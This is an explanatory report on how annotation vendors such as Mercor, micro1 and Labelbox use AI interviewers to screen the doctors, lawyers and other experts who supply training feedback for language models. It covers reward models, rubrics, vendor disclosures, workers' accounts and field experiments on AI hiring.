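# Using AI systems to screen and vet the human experts who supply AI training feedback

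## Why AI training needs human experts, and why they are screened

AI laboratories pay doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to judge and correct the output of language models, then train later models on those judgments. They often buy this work from vendors, companies that recruit expert annotators (people paid to apply their professional or academic knowledge to such work) and sell what they produce. At vendors such as Mercor and micro1, an applicant's first interview is with an AI interviewer, a system built on a language model that asks questions, follows up on the answers and usually scores them. The score influences who gets the work, so a language model helps choose the people whose judgments will shape other language models, and it is not obvious that it chooses well.

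### How one judgment enters a model

Training feedback covers all the human judgments that laboratories use to train or test a model, including comparisons between answers, written example answers, grading criteria and corrections. For example, a user might ask a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult with liver disease may take in a day, and the chatbot might produce two answers. One gives the usual adult maximum in fluent, confident prose. The other gives a lower limit, explains that a damaged liver handles the drug less well, and tells the user to check with a doctor. A physician who marks the second answer as better is giving training feedback.

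One comparison does very little. A laboratory collects thousands and uses them to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people would rate higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the usual mathematics. The reward model gives each answer a single number, r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

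P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The reward model's estimate of the probability that an annotator will prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each answer 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent. For every comparison in the data, the training procedure computes a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator chose. If the model scored the fluent paracetamol answer one point above the cautious one, it gave the cautious answer, which the physician chose, only 27 percent, and the penalty is 1.31. If the scores were reversed, the penalty would be 0.31. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty, so the cautious answer's score rises and the fluent one's falls.

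The laboratory then has the chatbot write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and uses reinforcement learning to change the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The physician never sees the new answers, most of which concern questions that no physician has judged.

One annotator's stray mistake has little effect on the reward model, but the model learns habits that many annotators share, because its training cannot distinguish them from good judgment. Lambert gives the example of a preference for long answers, a bias that can pass from the data into the finished model. The choice of annotators therefore matters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) lists it among the main design decisions in this kind of training, and finds that laboratories' technical reports often justify such decisions only in part or not at all.

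### Rubrics for longer work

Choosing the better of two answers works for short replies, but a legal brief or a treatment plan can be excellent in one part and dangerous in another, and a single verdict loses that information. For such work, laboratories use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) requires a rubric's criteria to be written in ordinary language, explicitly structured, and independent of one another. A grader must also be able to check each criterion separately and get the same result again.

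The physician's rubric for a longer paracetamol answer might give 5 points for stating the lower daily limit, 3 for warning that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol and 3 for asking about alcohol. It might subtract 2 for giving a dose without a time interval. An answer that states the limit and warns about cold remedies, but gives a dose without an interval, earns 6 points out of 11. Once the physician has written the rubric, a language model can apply it to thousands of answers, and the scores can serve as the reward in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes this method for medicine and science, with 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each question.

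Language models wrote its rubrics from reference answers because rubrics by human experts were scarce. Experts now often correct a model's draft instead of writing from scratch. In *ClinAlign* (2026), by Lyu, Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric for each of 7,034 pairs of medical answers. One physician proposed corrections, a second audited them, and both had to agree before the rubric was final. Three quarters of the rubrics needed only one round.

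### From crowd workers to specialists

Training early chatbots took people at nearly every step, and most of the work did not need a degree. Thousands of workers wrote example replies for a helpful assistant and rated the model's attempts. According to Lambert, this changed with GPT-4-class models, which were good enough to write and rate ordinary answers themselves. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and of a model's comparison at less than a cent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared ways of labelling answers and found that people working without a model's help did worse than people and models together, especially on questions with an objective answer.

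Training took a different path in programming and mathematics because a computer can often check the result, for example by running the code. Most professional work has no such test. According to *You Could Be Next*, a report in The Verge and New York Magazine that 凤凰网 carried in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to create such tests by writing strict criteria for good work in their fields. People are therefore needed mainly for work at the edge of what models can do, where neither a program nor an untrained reader can judge the answer.

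Lyu and colleagues found some evidence that trained readers judge differently from ordinary users. They had 111 physicians relabel answer pairs that ordinary users had already labelled, with three physicians to each pair. The physicians' choices matched the users' 60 to 64 percent of the time. But the physicians also differed a good deal among themselves. They were unanimous on 55.2 percent of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians drawn at random from the three agreed about 70 percent of the time. A laboratory could therefore get noticeably different feedback depending on which doctors it hires.

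The market has grown quickly. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported that Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, paying some of them hundreds of dollars an hour. Work at Mercor includes grading a model's financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics, as Angelo (2026) describes in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills.'* Mercor paid its contractors more than $1.5 million a day in October 2025, according to Contrary Research, which writes for investors, and more than $4 million a day by August 2026, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

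### Why a model conducts the first interview

Vendors need to recruit experts quickly. Lambert writes that a typical contract for comparison data runs for about six weeks, with a delivery every week. A vendor that spends a month on recruitment has therefore used up most of the schedule. Remote work at good hourly rates also attracts a great many applicants. Mercor's founders began by matching engineers to companies by hand, using WhatsApp and Google Sheets. Contrary Research reports that in 2023 they concluded this could not scale and built a 20-minute AI interview, and that by February 2025 the company had evaluated 468,000 applicants.

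*The 1,400 Hiring Sprint*, an advertisement by the vendor micro1 for its own product, gives the clearest example of the numbers involved. The company needed more than 1,400 doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts within a month, and over 100,000 people applied. Its AI interviewer, Zara, conducted more than 25,000 interviews, which micro1 estimates saved recruiters 13,000 hours, or about half an hour per interview. For roles with many openings, micro1 skipped the human screen altogether. The selection ratio, the share of candidates accepted, was about 1.4 percent of applicants and 5.6 percent of interviews. At ratios that low, small differences in score can change the outcome for many candidates.

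Ordinary employers face the same costs. For *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) advertised one junior software post and received 34,493 applications. Interviewing each applicant for half an hour would have taken one recruiter more than eight years of full-time work. They argue that employers have long known that structured interviews predict performance better than résumés do, but have used them only for a few finalists because of the cost. Two of the paper's four authors have ties to micro1, on whose platform the experiment ran, which calls for some caution about the findings on quality, though hardly about the number of applicants.

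### What a good score would have to do

Psychologists who study hiring tests ask first about reliability, which is how consistent a score stays when the same candidate or answer is scored again. If an AI interviewer gives the same recording 82 on Monday and 61 on Tuesday, who gets hired depends on luck. Reliability also limits how well a score can predict any outcome, because the correlation between them cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A reliability of 0.64, for example, allows a correlation of at most 0.8.

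A screening score can be reliable but useless, for instance if it consistently rewards long answers. Criterion validity is how well the score predicts the outcome that matters, which for expert annotators is the quality of their feedback. Convergent validity is how well the score agrees with another measure of the same skill, such as a human expert's rating. Convergent validity is much easier to establish, and vendors and researchers report it more readily. Aka and colleagues had an independent expert review 60 recorded AI interviews, and the expert agreed with the AI on 96.1 percent of skill classifications. These classifications recorded only whether the candidate had shown any proficiency in a skill. The study has no data on later job performance, so it does not establish criterion validity for software engineers, let alone for people who grade a model's answers.

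A model used as an interviewer might show self-preference, the tendency to rate text it wrote, or could have written, above equally good text from other sources. Lambert cites this as a known flaw of models that act as judges. A preference leak is any effect of the interviewing model's own tastes or opinions on which candidates pass. Auditors check for unequal treatment of groups using the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 6 percent of one group pass and 8 percent of another, the first group's ratio is 0.75.

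Screening becomes circular when a model, or one like it, helps choose the people whose judgments are meant to correct it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy but has little systematic bias, while a model's feedback has little noise and more bias. Laboratories pay more for human feedback partly to avoid the model's own errors. If an AI interviewer favors candidates who reason as it does, the people it selects can reintroduce some of those errors.

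How much this should worry a laboratory depends on what it wants from annotators. Coyne distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgment to new cases, those who supply independent evidence, and those who speak for the public. Like-minded annotators are no problem for a laboratory that wants its own views extended, so long as the views they share really are the laboratory's. But a laboratory that hires a cardiologist wants evidence about cardiology, and a cardiologist who passed the screening because they agreed with the model is a weaker check on the model.

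### Three links between an interview and a model

For an interviewer's preferences to reach a finished model, three things must hold:

1. The interview decides who is selected.
2. Who is selected changes the feedback.
3. The feedback changes the model.

Most researchers test either AI screening or human training feedback, but not both. Aka and colleagues, for example, show that reports from AI interviews change which candidates recruiters put forward, but those candidates were applying for engineering jobs and supplied no training feedback.

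Changing who gives feedback can change that feedback substantially. Using two existing datasets, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the annotators with the most inconsistent answers flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. But they identified those annotators from the ratings themselves, whereas an interviewer has to decide before there are any ratings. *ClinAlign*, which involved physicians, is also relevant but has a similar limit, because doctors differ from laypeople far more than doctors who pass an interview are likely to differ from doctors who fail it.

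*ClinAlign* also shows that feedback can change a model. After a small model was trained on the physician-checked data, its score rose from 5.2 to 22.9 percent on the hard portion of HealthBench, a test of answers to realistic health questions. The data included both GPT-5.1's drafts and the physicians' corrections, so the gain does not measure the physicians' contribution alone.

Effects can also shrink from one step to the next. If an interviewer's preferences raise the share of annotators with some opinion from 50 to 60 percent, and people with this opinion choose differently from the others on one pair of responses in ten, the interviewer has changed about 1 percent of individual labels. Majority voting may remove part of that change. Reinforcement learning can instead amplify an effect, because it pushes a model toward whatever scores higher, and a small but consistent difference in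 reward can become a visible habit. It is hard for outsiders to find out whether shrinking or amplification is stronger in commercial training. As Lambert points out, laboratories keep the process closed, and there are few tools for checking whether a model's behavior matches even the written instructions its annotators received.

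## What vendors' documents and applicants' accounts show

Mercor's *FAQ* sets out the company's rules for applicants. micro1's *Sourcing, vetting, and training experts* and *Alignerr Connect*, from the data-labelling company Labelbox, are sales pages aimed at AI laboratories. Labelbox calls its annotators Alignerrs. All three documents are about selecting people who train AI, so they apply directly, unlike most research on AI interviewers. But they describe procedures and give few results, and each company chose what to leave out. Journalists who have talked to annotators supply some of the missing information.

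Other vendors recruit from the same professions. Bloomberg names Turing, Surge AI and Scale AI, and the job platform Handshake began placing its users in AI training work in 2025. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 workers with degrees, and Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals. These claims don't show how the companies chose their workers. Mercor, micro1 and Labelbox use AI interviewers, but this doesn't establish whether the same is true of Turing, Surge, Handshake, Scale's annotation platform Outlier, or Prolific, which supplies participants for research.

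### From application to interview

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026). One of them, a former journalist given the pseudonym Katya, had lost content-marketing work to automation. She clicked on a LinkedIn post from a company called Crossing Hurdles, which promised copywriting jobs from $45 an hour. The link led to Mercor, where the first step was to talk on camera to an AI named Melvin. She thought it looked like a scam and closed the page. A few weeks later she was still unemployed, and when Mercor invited her to apply, she did. Melvin, a male voice with no face, asked specific questions about her résumé. She found the conversation strange but mostly pleasant, and Mercor offered her a job some weeks later.

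An application to Mercor can include a résumé, a form and an AI interview, which the candidate may complete in any order. The AI interviewer asks about the role for roughly 20 minutes, produces a transcript and evaluates the answers. Mercor advises candidates to be brief and to avoid long pauses, during which the AI may interrupt. Mozibox Research's *My AI Interview Experience for Mercor's Medical Role* (2025), a post on a blog about physicians' careers, describes the interviewer as adaptive but at times abrupt. A physician who pauses to work out a dose may therefore be interrupted.

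Mercor keeps the result of an interview and reuses it whenever another listing requires the same one. This spares candidates some repetition, but one misjudgment can affect their applications to several listings. Candidates can retake an interview up to three times in total across all the applications that use it. Each retake resets the application's progress, and hiring managers can see how many retakes a candidate has used. Mercor gives inconsistent advice on when to use them. Its FAQ offers retakes to candidates who want to strengthen their answers, but its online waiting room tells them to save retakes for technical problems. Candidates who follow the waiting-room advice may be competing with people who have already practiced the same interview three times.

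These rules also change. Under an older version of Mercor's FAQ, *AI Interview*, candidates who had used all their retakes could request one more if they could prove a technical fault, and could expect a reply within two to four weeks. The current version includes neither provision. Anyone comparing scores from different months would need to know which rules were in force.

Mercor's candidates cannot ask for a human interviewer. The company calls the AI interview its "standard and only method for screening talent" and rules out chat, telephone or any other medium. It also refuses to give candidates their recordings or transcripts. If the software transcribed a doctor's "hypotension" as "hypertension", the doctor would have no way to find out, and so no grounds for a complaint.

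Recruitment at micro1 starts with a laboratory's request. Recruiters search a pool of people the company already knows and advertise on LinkedIn and similar sites if the pool falls short. New applicants answer qualifying questions, such as which country they live in and what pay they expect, and are then invited to the AI interview. The interview covers three to five skills for five to seven minutes each, or 15 to 35 minutes in total.

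The micro1 interviewer generates new questions for each candidate and skips topics that the candidate cannot discuss. Mercor forbids candidates from sharing its questions, which suggests that it reuses some of them. New questions are harder to leak, but they make scores harder to compare. For example, one cardiologist may get a question about a common arrhythmia, while an equally knowledgeable cardiologist gets one about a rare congenital defect. Unless the scoring accounts for the difference in difficulty, some of the gap between their scores will be due to luck.

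Labelbox and micro1 both call their interviewer Zara. micro1 writes that Zara began as an internal tool and that it later sold the software to other companies as a service. Labelbox attaches a trademark sign to the name and describes Zara as its own AI interviewer. Neither company mentions the other, and it is unclear from their public descriptions whether Labelbox sells micro1's software under its own name or the two have separate products with the same name. Researchers have run hiring experiments on micro1's platform, but their findings would be evidence about Labelbox only if the product were the same. A laboratory might also buy feedback from both vendors to get independent judgments, and if the same interviewer had selected both groups of experts, its quirks would affect both groups.

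### Proctoring and the annotation test

Vendors monitor remote interviews because it is easy to cheat in them. Candidates at micro1 share their webcam and screen, and a proctoring program analyses both on the candidate's own device, which micro1 presents as a privacy measure. Mercor requires access to the camera and microphone and, for some interviews, to the candidate's whole screen. It permits grammar and wording checks but forbids candidates to use a language model to compose their answers, rate a model's responses, write explanations or evaluate code. The last three are annotation tasks, so Mercor seems to have written the rule for paid work as well as for interviews.

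After the conversation, micro1 gives its expert candidates an annotation test, which is also proctored. They read instructions like those for a real project and do an exercise in their own specialty, which software scores. Engineers also take a coding test with AI-generated problems. The annotation test is closer to the actual work than any other step the three companies describe. A physician who can explain in an interview how the liver handles paracetamol may still miss a dangerous sentence in a fluent answer.

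The test's quality depends on what the software compares the answers with. If a panel of physicians wrote the answer key, the score measures agreement with physicians, but if a language model wrote it or grades the candidate's written reasons, the score partly measures agreement with that model. A candidate would then lose marks for spotting an error the model had missed, which is the kind of error laboratories hire experts to catch. micro1 does not specify where the key comes from.

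According to Dzieza, Katya joined Mercor without doing a trial task. Her interview was followed by a contract, a background check and monitoring software for her computer, and then she started work.

### Where people enter the process

Mercor's description of the AI interview as its only screening method is hard to take literally. Angelo reported in January 2026 that Mercor staff review the interviews. In two advertisements from 2026, Mercor also sought people to interview experts it had already shortlisted. One, *EPM Recruiter*, covers law, finance, healthcare and engineering. The other, *Expert Interviewer*, covers specialist engineers, such as those who look for security flaws or write code for graphics processors. Both advertisements were for expert panels serving AI laboratories. The interviewers hold structured conversations of about 20 minutes and use a rubric to assess each expert's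 depth of knowledge, communication and fitness to evaluate AI. They then mark the expert "advance", "hold" or "pass" (presumably a rejection).

Most likely, the AI interviews every applicant first, and some projects add a human interview for the few who pass. Angelo's "review" could mean that someone watches the whole recording or only glances at a score.

Having a person interview everyone on a shortlist would be cheap. Mercor offered its interviewers $50 to $60 an hour, so a 20-minute conversation costs $17 to $20, not counting time for scheduling and notes. According to Angelo, the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. Interviewing each of them once would have cost about $600,000 at the higher rate, less than half of what Mercor was paying its contractors per day that October. With five people shortlisted for every place, the interviews would cost $3 million, or two days of contractor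 pay. Cost is a good reason to use AI in the first round, which has hundreds of thousands of applicants, but a much weaker reason to do without human interviewers in the last round.

A later human interview can screen out a lawyer whom the AI overrated, but it can't rescue one whom the AI underrated, because the recruiter never meets that lawyer. It is unclear from the advertisements whether interviewers see the AI's score beforehand, so their judgment may not be fully independent of it. The advertisements ask for experience in recruiting or vetting experts but do not require a background in law or medicine, so an interviewer assessing a cardiologist's depth of knowledge may have to rely mostly on the rubric and the cardiologist's manner.

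The amount of human review at micro1 seems to depend on the job. micro1 says its recruiters read a report on each interview and can open the annotation exercise to see the candidate's answers. But during its drive to hire more than 1,400 experts in a month, it skipped that review for high-volume roles and cut the time from application to offer from three weeks to three days. About three quarters of the applicants never reached the interview because they gave up or failed an earlier step, and micro1 does not give separate figures for the two.

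Labelbox lets its customers help choose annotators. It says that 3 percent of applicants pass its "series of human and AI interviews". A laboratory can then filter the accepted annotators by skill, read their interview transcripts and assessment scores, and select the ones it wants. An interview can therefore affect selection twice, once when Labelbox admits the candidate and again when the customer reads the transcript. Labelbox advertises access to transcripts as a benefit for customers, while Mercor's candidates cannot get transcripts of their own interviews.

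### Assignment and monitoring

Once hired, an expert may do work that has little to do with the interview. Katya's first project was to write prompts, model answers and grading criteria. It stopped two days after she joined, and Mercor soon cancelled it. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory call. The work was rating chatbot conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Dzieza also describes Lindsay, a graphic designer and illustrator in her fifties, who labelled the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour alongside roughly 5,000 others. In November 2025 Mercor closed that project and invited its workers to do the same job for $16 an hour. Angelo mentions a contractor with a background in news and social-media marketing who transcribed and rated videos.

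Interview scores may predict good feedback on some tasks but not others. For example, a conversation about a designer's portfolio may predict how well the designer would judge a model's page layouts, but not how well they would label videos. A vendor that checks its interviews against later performance would have to do so separately for each kind of task.

Vendors do record annotators' performance. Labelbox shows its customers each annotator's efficiency and rework rate (how often work has to be redone). micro1's *White-glove human data engine for frontier AI Labs* lists speed, error rates, cost per task and quality. It also describes three layers of review, in which domain experts check accuracy, managers check consistency and project leads take a final look. Such review should catch many individual mistakes, but it would be less effective against an opinion that most of the annotators share,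 particularly if the reviewing experts had passed the same AI interview.

At Mercor, software called Insightful tracked working time to the second, and time it classed as unproductive could be deducted from a worker's pay. Chris, who had written for reality television, told Dzieza that colleagues who admitted to running over the target time would be gone the next day. He began switching the software off while he read instructions, and worked unpaid when a task took too long. In a passage reprinted by Longreads, Dzieza writes that success depends partly on each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

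This kind of pressure can spoil feedback even from well-chosen people. One retail expert had to write requests that a model could not handle. Mercor cut her target from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. She then turned off Insightful, asked Copilot and ChatGPT for requests they would fail to handle, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Even a perfect interview would have let her in, because she had real expertise, but the laboratory still got text partly written by a model. Every data company forbids such text, and employees of these companies told Dzieza they struggle to keep it out.

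The pressure also makes performance records a doubtful standard for judging an interview. If a company drops people for being slow, those who stay are either fast or need the money badly enough to work off the clock. An interviewer tuned to pick people who stay would favor the same traits, whether or not those traits accompany careful judgment.

Financial need also affects who applies. Futurism reports that Jen, also a pseudonym, had a PhD from an Ivy League university but was living with her sister and on food stamps when she applied to Mercor for work at $55 an hour. She, Katya and Lindsay all turned to this work because they had few alternatives. Dzieza's interviewees had all found work in the industry, so their accounts provide little evidence about the experts whom an AI interviewer wrongly rejected.

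### Claims about quality

Labelbox (2024) offers customers "the top 3% of data talent" and cites an acceptance rate lower than Harvard's. An acceptance rate falls when more unqualified people apply, even if the company hires the same experts. Even among applicants, the people accepted would be the top 3 percent only if the screen ranked ability perfectly. If screening scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true ability, which would be good for a hiring test, and both followed a bell curve, only about one in five of the people accepted would belong to the true top 3 percent. The group's mean ability would still be near the 87th percentile.

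According to micro1, candidates vetted by Zara passed final interviews at twice the rate of candidates from its manual process. The company gives neither the rates nor the number of candidates. Even if the figure is accurate, it might reflect only a stricter cutoff. For example, suppose a recruiter and an AI rank 100 candidates in the same order, and six of the top ten would pass a final interview, but only three of the next twenty. If the AI sends ten people forward and the recruiter sends thirty, 60 percent of the AI's candidates pass and 30 percent of the recruiter's do, although both ranked the candidates equally well. A fair comparison would have both methods select the same number of people from the same applicants, without the final interviewers knowing which method chose each candidate.

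Mercor makes the boldest claim, writing in *Mercor careers*, its profile on the job site Wellfound, that it is training models to predict job performance "better than a human can". The profile contains no evidence for this. The claim also seems to conflict with Mercor's promise in the FAQ not to train AI models on interview data. Both statements can be true if the predictive models learn from other records, or if Mercor counts such work as "enhancing the platform", a use of interview data that the FAQ allows.

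To support the claim, Mercor would need predictions from both the AI and experienced recruiters, made before the candidates started work, and ratings of the finished work by experts who had seen neither. It would also have to deal with a statistical problem. A company sees the work only of people it hired, and if it hired by score, their scores are all high and close together. This shrinks the correlation between score and performance:

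r_hired = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among everyone interviewed, and u is the spread of scores among those hired, divided by the spread among everyone interviewed. If a vendor hires the top 5.6 percent of interviewees, which is micro1's ratio of hires to interviews, u is about 0.37, and a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.21 among those hired. A weak correlation among current annotators would therefore not prove that an interview is useless. The most direct remedy is to hire some people at random from the middle of the ranking and see how they do.

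### What the companies leave out

Mercor's FAQ, micro1's account of its process and Labelbox's pages on Alignerr all omit the facts that an outsider would need most:

- They do not name the language model that conducts or scores the interview. Dzieza reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both been Mercor's clients. If an interviewer ran on a client's own model, that model would be helping to choose its own teachers.
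- The scoring prompts are missing, as are the weight of each skill and the score needed to pass. Without them, nobody outside can tell whether an interviewer rewards correct answers or polished ones.
- The companies give no error rates, such as how often a capable expert fails, how far a score moves when the same recording goes through twice, or how often the proctoring software accuses an honest candidate.
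- They do not disclose how often staff overrule the AI. A reviewer who agrees with it 99 times in 100 adds little, unless the AI is right that often.
- None of them reports how interview scores relate to the quality of the feedback that people go on to give.

Labelbox and micro1 could study the last of these with records they already keep. Labelbox shows assessment scores and rework rates in the same profile, and micro1 tracks the error rates of people its own interviewer scored. Either company could publish the correlation between its scores and these rates for each type of task, along with the number of annotators and the share of applicants hired, without revealing anything about any individual or client.

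## Field experiments with AI interviewers in real hiring

Vendors have not published results showing whether their interviews work, but researchers have run randomized experiments on AI interviewers in ordinary hiring. One team tested micro1's interviewer on software engineers. Another tested a voice agent on applicants for customer-service jobs, and a third tested recorded one-way interviews on applicants for technology jobs. None of these people were applying to supply training feedback, so a finding applies to expert annotators only if the reason behind it also holds for them.

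### What micro1's report adds to a résumé

Aka and colleagues describe how micro1's software scores an interview. Candidates have a 30- to 40-minute conversation, and technical candidates also complete a short coding task. A language model then rates each skill as Not Familiar, Junior, Mid-level or Senior, based on the transcript and any code. Recruiters receive these ratings, an overall score from 0 to 100, a proctoring score and a link to the recording, which they seldom open. The researchers had no access to the scoring prompts, although two of the four, Ali Ansari and Nima Yazdani, list micro1 as an affiliation.

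In their first experiment, the researchers advertised four engineering jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview. They randomly assigned the 1,108 people who completed it to one of two groups of recruiters. Both groups saw their candidates' résumés and scores for how well the résumés' keywords matched the job, but only one group also saw the AI's reports. The recruiters drew up shortlists, and a hiring manager interviewed the finalists without seeing the reports or knowing which group had chosen whom. Because every candidate in both groups had completed the AI interview, differences in willingness to talk to an AI cannot explain the result.

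About 46 percent of the finalists chosen with the report passed the manager's interview, against 29 percent of the others. The gap is 17.5 percentage points, but it comes from only 140 finalists. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment, is 8.5 points. The usual 95 percent interval is therefore

17.5 ± 1.96 × 8.5 = 17.5 ± 16.7, or 0.8 to 34.2 points.

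Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. For an employer who interviews 100 finalists, this interval runs from 1 to 34 more passes than the 29 expected without the report. The report probably helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. A permutation test also suggests that it helps. When the researchers shuffled the group labels among the finalists 5,000 times, a gap this large appeared in 3.4 percent of the shuffles.

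The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. Each recruiter worked in only one group, so if the recruiters who saw the reports were better judges, their skill would count as an effect of the AI. The standard error also treats the four jobs as the independent units, and with so few units this method often understates the uncertainty. The figures above count the 32 of 140 finalists who missed the final interview as failures. Leaving them out gives a gap of 20.4 points with a standard error of 9.7.

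The report changed whom the recruiters picked. Finalists chosen with it had résumé scores 5.5 points lower on average, but about 48 percent of them were rated Mid-level or better on every skill, compared with 23 percent of the other finalists. The hiring manager passed about 54 percent of candidates with such ratings, whether or not recruiters had used the report to choose them. So the report seems to have worked by leading recruiters to capable people with less impressive résumés. Adjusting for résumé score, job, age and gender raises the estimated gap to 28.7 points.

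### The same interviewer in a live search

The second experiment tested a whole recruitment process, using the junior software post that drew 34,493 applicants. Aka and colleagues assigned 25,536 of them to a process with an AI interview and 8,957 to one without. They had planned a 70/30 split but ended with 74/26, a difference too large to be due to chance. Removing people who applied more than once may have contributed to the difference. The two groups look almost identical on age, experience, education and résumé score.

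A quarter of the people invited to the AI interview completed it. micro1's software passed 287 of them, about 4.5 percent. Passing required at least a Mid-level rating in each of three programming skills and two years of experience. Recruiters could still choose anyone, but they ignored applicants who had not done the interview. They picked 35 finalists from each process.

Nineteen of the 35 finalists from the AI process passed the manager's interview, compared with 12 of the 35 from the conventional one. The gap is 20 percentage points with a standard error of 11.8, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −3 to 43. In a permutation test, shuffling alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15 percent of the time (p = 0.149). By the usual 5 percent standard, this experiment on its own does not show that the AI process was better. Adjusting for the finalists' characteristics raises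 the gap to 26.2 points and lowers the p-value to 0.031, so the conclusion depends on how much one trusts the adjustment. The AI process did better in both experiments, which strengthens the evidence somewhat.

The AI process also had nearly three times as many applicants to choose from, and the best 35 people in a larger pool tend to be better. Aka and colleagues simulated this advantage and found that it could account for up to 4.5 of the 20 points. The interview also gave recruiters information and removed applicants who were unwilling to complete it, and they had too few finalists to separate these effects.

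The vendor, micro1, presents the result with more confidence in *Better Together* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of the paper. The summary gives the pass rates of 54 and 34 percent without a standard error and concludes that the AI is a "smarter" filter. It also claims that employers needed 44 percent fewer final interviews for each suitable candidate, but the two pass rates imply 37 percent fewer.

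The finalists who did not pass may matter most for vetting expert annotators. Recruiters who had the AI's report put forward 35 people, and 16 of them failed or missed the final interview. A vendor that skips the human screen, as micro1 did for high-volume roles, has no hiring manager to reject such people and must rely on its annotation test to screen them out.

### Checking claims and predicting verdicts

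The report is useful partly because it exposes false or inflated claims. In the second experiment, 21 percent of the people who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill that the AI rated Not Familiar, and 7.5 percent had listed three. Aka and colleagues found nearly the same rate, 21.6 percent, among 720 earlier micro1 candidates for various jobs. Vendors have a similar problem because well-paid remote work attracts people who exaggerate. But a medical license is easier to verify than a claim to know JavaScript, so an interview may expose fewer false claims among doctors.

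The outside expert, a senior developer, checked this same judgment by reading the transcripts without knowing the AI's ratings. The developer agreed with the AI on 173 of 180 skill classifications (96.1 percent), and the AI was more lenient in all seven disagreements. This is good evidence that the model can recognize a candidate who knows nothing about a skill, but not that it can tell Junior from Mid-level, the distinction on which micro1's pass mark depends. The check also could not reveal a bad interview, because the developer read the answers to the AI's own questions. If the speech software had garbled an answer, both would have judged the same garbled text.

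To see where the AI interview report is most useful, the researchers studied 4,372 past candidates for 183 roles who had taken both an AI interview and a final human one. They trained one statistical model to predict the human verdict from the résumé score and background details, and another that also used the AI's ratings. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random candidate who passed above a random candidate who failed, so guessing scores 0.5. The AI's ratings helped most for junior roles, where they raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.79, compared with 0.78 to 0.86 for all other roles.

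Most expert annotators have long records, so the smaller gain is the better guide to what a vendor could expect, though still a rough one. The second category contains every job title the researchers had not listed as junior, and Aka and colleagues regard the value of AI interviews in senior or nontechnical work as an open question. All these candidates had also done well enough for a recruiter to advance them, and some hiring managers may have heard about the AI's report before deciding.

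### An AI asks the questions and people decide

micro1's system both asks the questions and rates the answers. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested the asking alone. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, which received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 for customer-service jobs in the Philippines paying about $280 to $435 a month. Of the 67,056 eligible applications, 40,103 went at random to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter. The remaining applicants could choose between the two.

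The AI identified itself at the start of the call and followed the same guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics such as commuting, work history and career goals. Applicants then took a test of language and reasoning. Whoever had conducted the interview, a human recruiter reviewed it together with the test results and decided whether to make an offer. The first version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), gives the detailed results:

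| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI interview raised offers by 12 percent, job starts by 18 percent and one-month retention by 17 percent. It produced about one extra offer for every 97 applicants. With so many applicants, the increase in offers is unlikely to be due to chance, and its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. Only 15 percent of the PSG recruiters surveyed had predicted more offers with the AI, and 61 percent had predicted worse interviews. Jabarian and Henkel add in the 2026 version of their paper that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive, so the extra offers do not seem to have come from a lower standard.

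It is less clear that the AI found people more likely to stay. Of the 763 people who started work after a human interview, 626 (82.0 percent) were still employed a month later, compared with 2,172 of 2,653 (81.9 percent) after an AI interview. The AI's advantage arose earlier, because more applicants received offers and more of those who accepted turned up on the first day. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's business school, Chicago Booth, states that among people who accepted an offer and started, those the AI had interviewed were 6 percent more likely to stay. In the paper, though, the 6 percent applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started.

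Jabarian and Henkel think applicants interviewed by the AI received more job offers because it gathered more useful information. It covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for recruiters. In the 2026 version, they call its style "controlled variance", meaning its interviews were more consistent than the recruiters' but still adapted to each applicant. They also found that recruiters scored the AI's interviews higher than their own, mainly by giving more middling scores and fewer low ones, but gave those scores less weight in their decisions and relied more on the language test. Speed may also have increased offers, because the AI could call applicants straight after the invitation and people looking for call-center work often apply to several companies at once. The AI also had failures that recruiters did not. Five percent of applicants refused to talk to it, and technical problems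 disrupted 7 percent of its interviews.

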